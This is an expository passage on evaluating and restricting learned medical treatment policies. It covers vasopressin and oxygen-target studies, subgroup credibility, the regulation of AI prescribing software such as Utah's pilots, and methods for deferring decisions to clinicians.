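A simple restricted policy might add vasopressin early only at certain norepinephrine doses, but the evidence conflicts on which doses. White, Costa-Pinto and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of early adjunctive vasopressin initiation for septic shock patients*, applied the g-formula to the records of 3,105 patients. They estimated mortality in intensive care at 18.45% if everyone started vasopressin within six hours and 19.34% if nobody did. The estimated effect was stronger at norepinephrine doses below 0.25, which is consistent with the VASST subgroup.

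*Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern. It used a doubly robust analysis of 2,415 patients in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the database used to build the AI Clinician. Adding vasopressin within three hours made no clear difference overall. Below a dose of 0.25, estimated mortality was 7.3 percentage points higher with vasopressin (95% interval from 0.5 lower to 15.6 higher). At 0.25 and above, it was 4.9 points lower (0.5 to 20.1 lower), but this result (p = 0.039) is not significant after the paper's correction for multiple tests. Doctors also tend to add vasopressin when a patient is deteriorating, and a single set of measurements at the start may not capture that.

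An attempt to replicate the findings in 568 patients from a second database, eICU, was inconclusive. Overall, vasopressin was estimated to raise mortality by 6.4 points, but the interval ran from 30 points lower to 25 points higher. Zhang and colleagues also studied epinephrine, another possible second drug, and estimated a benefit of 9.7 points in the first database and a loss of 0.7 points in the second. At low norepinephrine doses, the estimated benefits of epinephrine in the two databases were 10.9 and 13.7 points, but both intervals included zero.

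The same paper shows how much better a learned rule can look on its training data than on other patients. Zhang and colleagues fitted a small decision tree that chose among norepinephrine alone, added vasopressin and added epinephrine. Its estimated mortality was 27.9% in the patients used to fit it and 37.9% in held-out patients. When they resampled the data, the most common variable for the first split was chosen only about 20% of the time. They also misread one of their own results. Their discussion states that giving everyone epinephrine did worse than the clinicians, but its estimated mortality was lower, at 37.0% compared with 47.3%. Such a large gain from one drug is hard to believe.

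### Oxygen targets learned from a randomised trial

Ventilated patients need extra oxygen, but too much may harm them. Doctors adjust the amount to reach a target for oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen. Buell and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a lower or higher target would be better for each patient (*Individualized Treatment Effects of Oxygen Targets in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adults*, 2024). They trained it on 1,682 patients from PILOT, a US trial, and checked its predictions in 965 patients from ICU-ROX, a trial in Australia and New Zealand.

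In the second trial, the predicted effect of the lower target on 28-day mortality ranged from a fall of 27.2 percentage points to a rise of 34.4. Acute brain injury was more common among patients predicted to benefit from less oxygen, and sepsis was more common among those predicted to benefit from more. Patients tended to survive more often when they were randomly assigned to the target predicted to be better for them (p = 0.02). Buell and colleagues estimate that giving every patient their predicted better target would have reduced mortality by 6.4 percentage points compared with the random assignment (95% interval 1.9 to 10.9).

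This is much better evidence than finding in hospital records that patients did better when their care happened to match a rule, because chance decided whether an ICU-ROX patient got the target the rule favoured. Each patient was also assigned only one target, so there were plenty of patients whose treatment matched the rule. Training on PILOT likewise prevented the effects of doctors' judgements from being mistaken for effects of oxygen. A model can still fit noise in randomised data, so most of the support for the rule comes from the check in a separate trial.

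The estimated gain is still surprisingly large. About half of the patients had already received the favoured target by chance, so a 6.4-point gain means that average outcomes under the two targets differed by about 12.8 points. Few treatments in intensive care have an effect close to that size. The lower end of the interval implies a difference of 3.8 points, which is easier to believe and would still be important.

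Larger trials have mostly addressed the average patient. UK-ROX (Martin and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2025) randomised 16,500 ventilated patients in 97 intensive-care units to a low oxygen target or usual care. By 90 days, 35.4% of patients had died with the low target and 34.9% with usual care, an adjusted difference of 0.7 percentage points (95% interval −0.7 to 2.0). A hospital would gain little by lowering the target for everyone. The result doesn't contradict Buell and colleagues' model, because benefits in some patients and harms in others could again cancel out.

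UK-ROX could provide a stricter test of the model if its records contain the necessary measurements. An analyst would apply the model without retraining it, then compare the two arms separately among patients expected to benefit from less oxygen and those expected to benefit from more. With about 4,100 patients per arm in each group, the standard error would be about 1 percentage point, so even a 3.8-point difference should be detectable. The real difference might be smaller than in PILOT, because usual care in UK-ROX did not aim for a particularly high saturation.

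Mega-ROX, a trial planned for 40,000 patients, includes separate trials in people with sepsis and in people with brain injuries. Buell and colleagues' model tends to predict that higher oxygen targets help the first group and lower targets help the second. If the trials confirm this, hospitals could choose a target from the diagnosis alone, and researchers would have to show that the model improves on that. If the target makes no difference in either group, the model's largest predicted effects will be much harder to believe.

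### Testing the rules directly

The direct test of the oxygen model is to run it when ventilation begins, then randomise every patient to the lower or higher oxygen target, whatever the model predicts. Researchers could then estimate the effect of the target at each level of predicted benefit and see where, if anywhere, following the model helps. A trial that randomised patients to model-guided targets or usual care would be simpler to explain, but it would measure only the model's average effect. It could also make the model look good just because usual care used too much oxygen.

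Vasopressin is harder to test because the patient's state keeps changing. Software could run the OVISS model every hour and randomise a patient the first time the model recommends starting vasopressin and the doctor has not done so. One group would get vasopressin at once, and the doctor would decide whether and when to give it to the other. The safety condition for a restricted policy requires this comparison. The model might be right at some norepinephrine and lactate levels and wrong at others, so the trial would have to estimate the effect separately in groups defined in advance. Patients whose doctor wants to start vasopressin when the model recommends waiting would need their own randomisation.

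It would be easy to find patients in whom the rule would start vasopressin but the doctor has not. Among the external OVISS patients whose doctors never gave vasopressin, the rule would have started it in at least 81%. If mortality in the trial were 40%, about 2,000 patients per group would give a 90% chance of detecting a 5-point benefit, but detecting a 2-point benefit would take about 12,500 per group. These numbers apply to each state that a hospital wants to certify.

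FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes a pilot already under way at the Cleveland Clinic, with a planned 300 patients. The electronic health record randomises patients to early or standard vasopressin according to their norepinephrine dose. The pilot mainly aims to test whether the software can make the two groups start vasopressin at different norepinephrine doses. A trial of the OVISS rule would need a similar difference between its groups.

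## Approving a treatment for some patients only

Medicine has long limited treatments to some patients. A drug's label lists the conditions it is approved to treat (indications) and the patients who should not take it (contraindications). The anti-clotting drug prasugrel shows how a trial can lead to such limits. In 2007, the TRITON-TIMI 38 trial compared it with an older drug, clopidogrel, in 13,608 patients with a heart attack or unstable angina. Of those on prasugrel, 9.9% had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 12.1% on clopidogrel. But prasugrel also caused more serious bleeding. When the investigators counted bleeding as well, patients who had previously had a stroke or mini-stroke did worse on prasugrel (hazard ratio 1.54). Patients who were 75 or older or weighed under 60 kg had no net benefit, and the remaining patients did better on prasugrel.

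These results resemble the three-group example at the start. The FDA approved prasugrel in 2009 but contraindicated it for patients who had had a stroke or mini-stroke. The label also generally advises against the drug for patients aged 75 or older and suggests considering a lower dose for those under 60 kg.

The investigators identified these groups only after seeing the results. Such evidence would be weak support for giving a drug to more patients, but it can be enough for withholding one when an established alternative exists. Once a drug has shown an average benefit, its label allows it for everyone covered by the indication unless there is evidence that it harms them, whereas a restricted policy keeps patients on usual care until there is evidence that they would benefit from a change. Labels also restrict manufacturers more than doctors, who may legally prescribe a drug for other uses.

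Some labels require a companion test. Trastuzumab attacks breast cancers that make too much of a protein called HER2. The main trial enrolled 469 women with such cancers and found that adding the drug to chemotherapy lengthened the median time before the cancer progressed from 4.6 to 7.4 months. The FDA approved the drug in 1998 together with a test for HER2. The trial enrolled no other women, so it could not show whether they would benefit. A later trial, NSABP B-47, added trastuzumab to chemotherapy for women with early breast cancer and low HER2. After five years, 89.8% were alive without invasive disease, compared with 89.2% of those who had chemotherapy alone. This confirmed, about two decades after the approval, that restricting the drug had been right for these women.

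### Trials that select likely responders

The trastuzumab trial used enrichment. According to BioPharm International, the FDA's *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials* (2019) defines this as using a patient characteristic to choose in advance a population in which any effect of the drug is easier to detect. The previous sections showed how much smaller this can make a trial.

Another form of enrichment gives everyone the drug for a while and then randomises only those who seem to respond. If the early response is a poor guide to the final outcome, the drug may harm the patients selected. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. It randomised patients who had fewer extra beats on a drug either to continue it or to take a placebo. Among those on encainide or flecainide, 63 of 755 died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo,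 so the drugs more than doubled the death rate in patients who had seemed to respond to them. A learned policy rewarded for early improvements in blood pressure or lactate could also choose treatments that increase deaths.

An adaptive enrichment trial starts with a broad population and may narrow it partway through. Suppose a trial enrols 400 patients with severe septic shock and 400 with milder shock, and randomises half of each group to a new drug. The designers allow a one-sided error rate of 2.5%. They plan to look at the results from these 800 patients and, if only one group looks promising, enrol another 400 patients from that group alone.

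If they simply continued with whichever group looked better and pooled all its results, a useless drug would pass about 4.5% of the time, because the choice favours the luckier group. To keep the error rate at 2.5%, the designers fix these steps before the trial begins:

1. They calculate a p-value for each group after the first stage. Suppose it is 0.03 in severe shock and 0.60 in milder shock, so they continue only with severe shock.
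2. They also test the hypothesis that the drug helps neither group. Its first-stage p-value is twice the smaller of the two, or 0.06, which is the Bonferroni correction for having looked at two groups.
3. They calculate a separate p-value from the 400 new patients. Suppose it is 0.12.
4. They convert each p-value into a z-score, add the scores from the two stages and divide by √2. To claim a benefit in severe shock, they must reject both hypotheses, which means that both combined scores must exceed 1.96.

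| Hypothesis | First stage | Second stage | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No benefit in severe shock | 1.88 | 1.18 | 2.16 |
| No benefit in either group | 1.55 | 1.18 | 1.93 |

The trial narrowly fails. It would have succeeded with a second-stage p-value below about 0.11. An analyst who did not account for the choice between groups would have reported the 2.16 as a success.

This method works because the second-stage patients are new. If the drug is useless, their results are equally likely to be good or bad, however the designers chose the group. The test of the second hypothesis has a 2.5% error rate when the drug helps nobody, and the test of the first hypothesis has the same error rate when the drug helps only patients with milder shock. The designers can't change the weights after seeing the data.

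The TAPPAS trial tested a new drug for angiosarcoma, a rare cancer of the blood vessels. Its design allowed the investigators to continue after the interim analysis with only the patients whose tumours began in the skin, but they stopped the trial at that analysis because the drug showed no sign of helping.

### When to believe a subgroup effect

Most claims that a treatment works better in some patients come from trials that weren't designed to test them. Methodologists usually ask whether there was a good reason to expect the effect, whether a test of interaction supports it, how many subgroups the investigators examined and whether another trial has found the same thing.

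A test of interaction compares the effects in two groups directly. Suppose a drug raises survival by 5 points in men and 3 points in women, with a standard error of 2 points for each. The difference between the effects is 2 points, with a standard error of √(2² + 2²) = 2.8, so it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48). These results don't show that the drug works only in men, even though the effect is statistically significant in men (z = 2.5) and not in women (z = 1.5).

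Passing this test is not enough if the investigators looked at many subgroups. ISIS-2, which randomised 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks, found that aspirin saves lives. Its investigators also divided the patients by star sign to show how misleading subgroups can be. Aspirin appeared to increase deaths by 9% among Geminis and Libras (standard error 13) and reduce them by 28% among everyone else (standard error 5). A simple interaction test on these figures gives p = 0.008. But there are 66 ways to pick two star signs out of twelve, and multiplying the p-value by 66 to correct for this gives about 0.5. There is also no reason to expect star signs to change the effect of aspirin.

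Few published claims meet these standards. *Evaluation of Evidence of Statistical Support and Corroboration of Subgroup Claims in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Wallach and colleagues, 2017) found 117 subgroup claims in the abstracts of 64 trials. Only 46 had a significant interaction test, and of those, 13 came from subgroups chosen in advance and 1 was adjusted for multiple tests. Other researchers had tried to confirm just 5 of the 46, and they confirmed none.

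Five attempts are too few to give a reliable failure rate. A follow-up trial can also miss a real difference between subgroups, because detecting a difference in treatment effect between two equal halves of the patients takes about four times as many patients as detecting an overall effect of the same size. It is more certain that hardly anyone checks subgroup claims. A developer who certifies patient states from one dataset makes dozens of these claims at once.

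### Naming the patients who benefit

Schnell and colleagues proposed a way to make these claims together in 2016. Their method, credible subgroups, estimates how a treatment's effect varies with patients' characteristics, then produces two sets of patient types. *Bayesian credible subgroup identification for treatment effectiveness in time-to-event data* gives the definition. Let B be the unknown set of patient types that benefit. The method finds an exclusive set D and an inclusive set S such that

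P(D ⊆ B ⊆ S | data) > 1 − α.

With α at 5%, there is more than a 95% probability that every type in D benefits and that no type outside S does. The data do not show whether types in S but outside D benefit.

Suppose a trial records a severity score from 0 to 10, and the treatment's effect on survival changes linearly with the score. The estimated effect is −8 percentage points at a score of 0 and rises by 2 percentage points with each additional point of severity. The estimate is most precise in the middle of the scale. For the intervals at all scores to contain the true effects simultaneously with 95% probability, the analyst uses the estimate plus or minus 2.45 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96.

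| Severity score | Estimated effect | Interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4 | −7.3 to −0.7 | No benefit |
| 3 | −2 | −4.9 to 0.9 | Uncertain |
| 4 | 0 | −2.6 to 2.6 | Uncertain |
| 5 | 2 | −0.4 to 4.4 | Uncertain |
| 6 | 4 | 1.4 to 6.6 | Benefit |

D contains scores of 6 and above, and S contains scores of 3 and above. A separate one-sided test at the 5% level would also have certified a score of 5. In the terms used earlier, D is a set of certified states, and a restricted policy would treat only patients in D.

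The method pools information across neighbouring scores, so it needs fewer patients than separate Bonferroni-corrected tests. But it relies on the model fitting the data well. If the benefit rose up to a score of 7 and then fell, a method that fitted a straight line could certify the treatment for very ill patients whom it harms. And because the benefit is an average, some patients of a type in D may still do worse with the treatment.

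The analyst also has to decide what counts as a benefit. *Using the Bayesian credible subgroups method to identify populations benefiting from treatment* applies the method to Look AHEAD, a trial of intensive lifestyle change in people with type 2 diabetes, and counts any positive effect as a benefit, however small. A burdensome or risky treatment would need a higher threshold. In survival studies, the analyst must also choose a measure of benefit, such as a lower hazard ratio or longer average survival within a fixed period.

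### Genotype-guided warfarin

One rule for dosing warfarin, for example, helped some patients and harmed others. People need very different doses, partly because of variants in two genes. *CYP2C9* affects how quickly the body clears the drug, and *VKORC1* affects how sensitive a person is to it. Researchers fitted algorithms to data from past patients to predict the right dose from these genes and factors such as age and body size.

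The COAG trial (Kimmel et al., 2013) randomised 1,015 US patients to dosing by an algorithm that used genetic information or one that did not. Over the first four weeks, patients' clotting was in the target range 45.2% of the time with genetic information and 45.4% without it, an adjusted difference of −0.2 percentage points (95% interval −3.4 to 3.1).

The effect differed by race. Among Black patients, who made up 27% of the trial, the genetic algorithm reduced time in range by 8.3 points, from 43.5% to 35.2%. Among the other patients, it increased time in range by 2.8 points, which could be chance (p = 0.15). The two effects almost cancel in the average: 0.27 × (−8.3) + 0.73 × 2.8 = −0.2.

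The harm to Black patients is more credible than most subgroup findings. The investigators had planned to compare Black patients with the others and had stratified the randomisation by race. The interaction test was significant (p = 0.003), and there is a plausible biological explanation. The algorithm included two *CYP2C9* variants, \*2 and \*3, that are common in people of European ancestry. It lacked others, including \*5, \*6, \*8 and \*11, that are found mainly in people of African ancestry and also slow the clearance of warfarin. The algorithm would treat a patient with one of the omitted variants as having normal clearance and recommend too high a dose. Randomisation prevented confounding, but the patient state still left out something that determined the right treatment.

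EU-PACT, a trial of 455 patients in Britain and Sweden that Pirmohamed and colleagues published at the same time, had a different result. Over 12 weeks, time in range was 67.4% with genetic information and 60.3% with ordinary dosing (an adjusted difference of 7.0 points, 95% interval 3.3 to 10.6). Almost all of its patients were white, so the missing variants hardly mattered. Its genetic group also had an easier standard to beat, because the control group started on standard loading doses, while COAG's control group had doses tailored to age, body size and other facts. EU-PACT therefore shows a benefit over fixed starting doses in patients like its own, but neither that benefit nor the result for non-Black patients in COAG establishes that genetic information adds anything to a good clinical algorithm.

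The Clinical Pharmacogenetics Implementation Consortium, which writes guidelines on using genetic tests, took account of this in 2017. For patients of African ancestry, it recommends ignoring the genetic results and dosing on clinical grounds unless the test covers the additional variants. This is similar to a restricted policy that falls back on the clinical algorithm, as the standard of care, when the genetic algorithm lacks the information it needs.

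### What regulators ask of software

In the United States, some software that recommends treatments isn't legally a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support for health professionals if it doesn't analyse medical images or signals and the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A policy that computes doses from data on thousands of past patients is hard to review, especially in an emergency. In 2022 the FDA issued guidance that software for time-critical decisions would generally not qualify. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its guidance for software that makes a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate, but the exemption still covers only tools for professionals.

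If the software is a medical device, its maker must state an intended use, which works like a drug's indication. In 2018 the FDA authorised DreaMed Advisor, the insulin software discussed earlier, for people with type 1 diabetes who use an insulin pump and a glucose sensor. The evidence required varies, and many devices reach the market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing one, which doesn't require a trial showing that patients do better.

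Makers normally need new approval to change their software significantly, which is awkward if they retrain it regularly. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the plan is approved, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The changes must generally keep the software within its intended use. A maker could use such a plan to improve a sepsis policy for patients it already covers, but would usually have to apply again to extend the policy to a new group. The plan could also include tests to prevent the gradual decline described in the section on non-inferiority.

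The European Union's Medical Device Regulation classifies software by how much harm a wrong decision could do. Software that informs treatment is at least class IIa, and it is class III, the highest, if its errors could cause death. The maker has to show an acceptable balance of benefit and risk for the software's stated purpose. The AI Act will add requirements on data quality, human oversight and record-keeping for many such products, though these do not yet apply to medical devices. Under the Act, changes that the maker specified at the original assessment do not require a new one.

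Neither system requires proof of benefit in each patient state. Regulators can demand evidence for particular groups and narrow the intended use, but within that use they mostly judge the product as a whole.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah can suspend its own rules for companies that agree to a safety plan. In October 2026 it began a one-year pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the AI treats only adults without severe acne and can select only preapproved topical treatments, based on photographs and structured questions.

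*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews prescriptions after the AI has issued them, and after that checks a weekly sample. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* differs on the second stage, which it describes as covering the next 500 or so patients. Patients check in weekly, and those who don't improve go to a clinician.

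An earlier pilot, running since January 2026, is riskier. It uses a chatbot from the company Doctronic to handle requests to renew prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists the permitted drugs, which include antidepressants, contraceptives and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. It excludes controlled substances, new prescriptions and changes to treatment. Physicians review renewals before they are issued for the first 250 patients and after they are issued for the next 1,000, then check 5–10% each month.

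The original list also included flecainide, the drug that increased deaths in the arrhythmia trial. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the state has since removed several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeats, which was probably flecainide. Alan Smith, who heads the state's medical licensing board, told the newspaper that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops internal bleeding, and that patients' circumstances have often changed when he sees them after six months. A drug on the list may therefore be wrong for a patient at renewal, even if it was right when a doctor prescribed it.

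In April 2026, 11 of the Utah Medical Licensing Board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal, and it invited the board to help assess how often the AI and physicians agreed.

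Those figures are now available for the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the company's own physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 28%, they agreed with the AI 69% of the time and otherwise thought it too cautious. Overall, they agreed with the AI on about 85% of requests, or 655 renewals and 193 refusals per 1,000. If the physicians would have renewed wherever they thought the AI too cautious, approving every request would have matched their decisions 74% of the time.

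The company also reports that 97% of recommended renewals were accepted by at least one of two physicians. The second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could only raise the percentage. The state has started an independent review.

An AI's agreement with physicians doesn't show that patients do as well with it as with physicians, as the American College of Physicians pointed out in a letter to the board. An AI that copied a common prescribing mistake would score highly on agreement. Nolla's claims that clinicians agreed with over 96% of its recommendations, and that it tested more than 10,000 cases before launch, have the same weakness.

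The early stages also cannot rule out rare harms. If none of 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. With 1,250 patients, the upper limit falls to about 0.24%, but spread evenly over Doctronic's 191 drugs, that is fewer than 7 patients per drug. In its spring 2026 update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. However, physicians had authorised every renewal, so this record doesn't show how safe the AI is without a doctor. Once reviewers check only 5% of renewals, they have a 60% chance of missing every dangerous renewal in a month that has 10.

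The limits in both pilots therefore rest mainly on clinicians' judgement about which drugs and patients are low-risk. Trials have shown that many of the drugs work, but no trial has shown that patients do better when these AIs make the decision, overall or in any particular clinical state. The state acknowledged in the same update that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases.

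The pilots may still help people who would otherwise go without treatment. Utah could find out by randomising applicants between the AI and the usual route to a prescription, then comparing days without medication, side effects and hospital visits for each class of drug. The monthly reports have no comparison group.

Federal law could also stop the pilots. Law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review. Patients use both systems directly, so the exemption for software that supports professionals' decisions would not cover either system. Doctronic regards its AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate, and its executives would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer whether they had sought the FDA's permission. As of July 2026, the FDA had not authorised any AI chatbot.

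## Handing the remaining decisions back to clinicians

A restricted policy leaves every uncertified state to clinicians. The proof that it does no harm depends on clinicians treating those patients as well as they did before deployment. In the opening three-group example, using the policy only in the 60% of patients who benefit raised overall survival by 1.8 percentage points. If survival among the other 40% fell by 4.5 points, perhaps because their doctors were distracted or out of practice, that gain would disappear.

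Deferral means a system hands a decision to a clinician instead of making a recommendation. A hospital can arrange this in three ways. The software can show nothing outside the certified states, so clinicians decide as usual. It can show advice for every patient and leave each decision to the clinician. Or it can act on its own and hand over when a set condition arises, as an insulin pump does when its glucose sensor fails and as Utah's acne pilot does when a patient doesn't improve. Showing nothing is closest to ordinary care, but a doctor who is used to seeing a recommended dose may take a blank screen to mean the patient needs nothing.

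The decisions clinicians want help with may also differ from those where a policy can be certified. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* reports that intensive-care clinicians experienced friction when its AI intervened in straightforward decisions, such as giving fluid for low blood pressure. They were more open to it where practice varies, as in deciding how much fluid to give. Records of straightforward decisions tend to be the most consistent, so a cautious policy may give most of its advice on the decisions where clinicians least want help.

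### When to hand over

Early methods for learning when to defer considered each decision separately and handed over if the clinician was likely to do better on that one. During a course of treatment this can be too late, because the policy's earlier choices may already have put the patient in a worse state. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, compare handing over now with waiting one more step. In one course the policy makes the current decision, and in the other the clinician does. Both courses then continue with the same mixture of policy and clinician, which the method has already worked out by starting from the last decision and going backwards. The software defers if

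P(V_policy < V_clinician − c) > τ.

The two V terms are the expected outcomes of the two courses of action, c is a penalty for using the clinician's time, and τ is the highest risk of a worse outcome that the hospital will accept. The probability comes from sampling many models of the disease that fit the data.

In the earlier example of states A and B, the learned treatment in A helped only if the policy continued in B. If the hospital requires clinicians to take over in B, survival from A is 40% if the policy treats the patient in A and 70% if the clinician does. The method accounts for the later handover, so it hands the patient to the clinician in A. A method that evaluates only the immediate decision might wait until B.

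The choice of c and τ determines whether the burden of proof falls on the software or on clinicians. With c at 2 points of survival and τ at 50%, the software still makes decisions for patients whom clinicians would probably treat slightly better, so c works like a non-inferiority margin. A restricted policy would need c at zero and a small τ, such as 5%.

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on an artificial problem, a diabetes simulator and two comparisons based on HIV records. Higher scores are better, and the scales differ between rows.

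| Test | Learned policy alone | Expert alone | Policy with deferral | Decisions deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial problem | −1.8 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 51% |
| Diabetes simulator | 13.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 40% |
| HIV, first comparison | 5.8 | 14.1 | 14.8 | 34% |
| HIV, second comparison | 3.3 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 46% |

The combination did better than either the learned policy or the expert alone in every comparison, though in the first HIV comparison its lead over the expert was barely larger than the margin of error. In the artificial problem, a version that considered only immediate rewards did best by always deferring to the expert, so it barely improved on the expert's results.

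No clinician took part in these tests. The diabetes "expert" was another learned policy with some random choices mixed in, and the HIV experts were drug regimens from guidelines or clinical collaborators. A program standing in for a clinician takes over instantly, with full knowledge of the patient, and never gets out of practice. The results therefore help to decide when a handover would be worthwhile if clinicians performed as assumed in the model.

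### Using the clinician's intention

Clinicians often know things that the records leave out, and the treatment they intend to give is a clue to what they know. Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2022), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, use this intention as an input. The software asks what the doctor would do before recommending anything, then chooses a treatment based on both the record and the answer. For a patient with record l whose doctor intends treatment a′, the rule picks the treatment a with the highest

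E(Yᵃ | A = a′, L = l),

the average outcome under treatment a among patients with that record and that intention. Stensrud and colleagues call this rule superoptimal. On average it does at least as well as the doctors and at least as well as the best rule that uses the record alone, because "always do what the doctor intends" and "ignore what the doctor intends" are both among the rules it chooses from.

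Suppose half of patients have record X, half have record Z, and the decision is whether to give a drug.

| Record | Doctor intends to | Share of patients with that record | Survival with drug | Survival without drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Give it | 40% | 70% | 50% |
| X | Withhold it | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| Z | Give it | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| Z | Withhold it | 50% | 80% | 70% |

Doctors can tell which patients with record X need the drug. Survival in this group is 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 90 = 82% if doctors decide, 70% if everyone gets the drug and 74% if nobody does. For patients with record Z, doctors' judgement adds nothing, and survival is 75% if they decide and 80% if everyone gets the drug. An algorithm that uses only the record would withhold the drug from patients with record X and give it to those with record Z, for an average survival of 77%. If doctors decide for everyone, the average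 is 78.5%. Letting doctors decide for patients with record X and giving the drug to everyone with record Z raises it to 81%.

An analyst can find this rule without seeing the table. For record Z, survival would be 80% with the drug in a randomised trial and 75% in records of ordinary care. The difference comes only from the half of patients whose doctors would withhold the drug. Their survival with the drug must be (80 − 0.5 × 80) / 0.5 = 80%, compared with the recorded 70% without it. For record X, ordinary care beats both arms of the trial, which is a stronger reason for the software to defer than a lack of evidence for the policy.

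*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an extreme case, a casino where no machine pays more on average than another, whether gamblers follow their inclinations or choose at random. A player's inclination shows which machine that player should use, though neither average does. If the records already contain everything relevant that doctors know, the doctors' intentions add no information, and the superoptimal rule is the same as the ordinary optimal one.

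For patients with a given record, the analyst needs to know the average outcome under each treatment, which treatments doctors chose, and how their patients did. The example took the average outcomes from a trial and the rest from records of ordinary care, but a trial that asks for each doctor's intention before randomising could supply everything. Records alone can be enough under further assumptions, for example when they include a factor that affected which treatment patients got but was otherwise unrelated to the outcome. The method also requires doctors to accept being overruled, as half of those treating record Z would be. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) objects that overruling a doctor or patient is often impossible or unethical. A doctor who expects to be overruled also has little reason to think carefully before stating an intention, which would gradually make the intention less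 informative.

Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, avoid having to ask clinicians what they intend to do at each of several decisions. Under an initiation regime, clinicians treat the patient as usual until switching to the algorithm is expected to improve outcomes, and the algorithm then makes all later decisions. Before the switch, the treatment a clinician intended is the one they gave. On average, the best such regime does at least as well as both clinicians and the conventional optimal policy.

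In a 1998 trial of anticoagulant dosing by Poller and colleagues, physicians chose the first three weeks of doses for 79% of patients in the computer arm, until the computer had enough history for them to trust it. Clotting was closer to target in that arm than under standard care. The trial didn't test a computer that dosed everyone from the first day, so it can't show that waiting helped. To find the best time to switch to the computer, researchers could leave patients in ordinary care and randomise them into the trial at different stages. Laurendeau and colleagues prove that an ordinary sequential trial plus separate records of usual care is not enough to find that time without further assumptions.

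### How advice changed doctors' sepsis decisions

All of these methods assume the software can use the clinician's decision without changing it. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, measured how advice affects that decision. Their system finds the 100 four-hour blocks in MIMIC-IV that are most similar to the patient. It then recommends whichever of 12 fluid and vasopressor combinations had the lowest death rate in those blocks.

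They first evaluated the system on the records of 6,928 patients it had not been trained on, using weighted importance sampling. Its policy scored 2.97 points more than the clinicians' (95% interval 1.22 to 4.61). A policy gained 15 points when a patient survived and lost 15 when a patient died, so if the whole difference came from survival, there would be roughly 10 fewer deaths per 100 patients. That is implausibly large, weighted importance sampling has the weaknesses described earlier, and the advantage was uneven.

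| Measure of complexity | Patients | AI's score minus clinicians' (95% interval) | Difference from the AI's advantage in other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible treatments differ widely | 2,767 | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) | −4.83 (p = 0.026) |
| Abnormal results in at least five of eight areas | 1,465 | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) | −6.00 (p = 0.026) |
| At least four plausible treatments | 1,104 | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) | −4.78 (p = 0.09) |
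| Severe organ failure (SOFA of 10 or more) | 1,819 | 2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) | −0.14 (p = 0.94) |

By the first three measures, the AI's advantage over clinicians disappeared in complex cases, though none of the intervals shows that the AI did worse. A hospital might therefore use the AI's advice only in simpler cases. But it couldn't sort patients into these groups during treatment, because a patient counted as complex if the criterion held in at least 20% of the four-hour blocks of the stay, which nobody knows until the stay is over.

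In the experiment, 228 US critical care physicians each chose treatments for four to six complex cases based on real patients. Five sepsis specialists had already rated the 14 to 16 possible treatments for each case on a seven-point scale, and the highest-rated counted as best. Sivaraman and colleagues randomly assigned each physician to one form of advice and withheld it for one randomly chosen case.

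| Advice shown | Chose a best treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given a single recommendation did much better than if they had always followed it, but so did physicians given no advice. The rise from 47.1% with no advice to 56.3% with a single recommendation could be due to chance (p = 0.077), and neither of the other forms of advice differed significantly from no advice. Physicians did better with a single recommendation than with a list of options to avoid (p = 0.002), though the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.049) in the analysis that Sivaraman and colleagues had preregistered, which used the full seven-point ratings.

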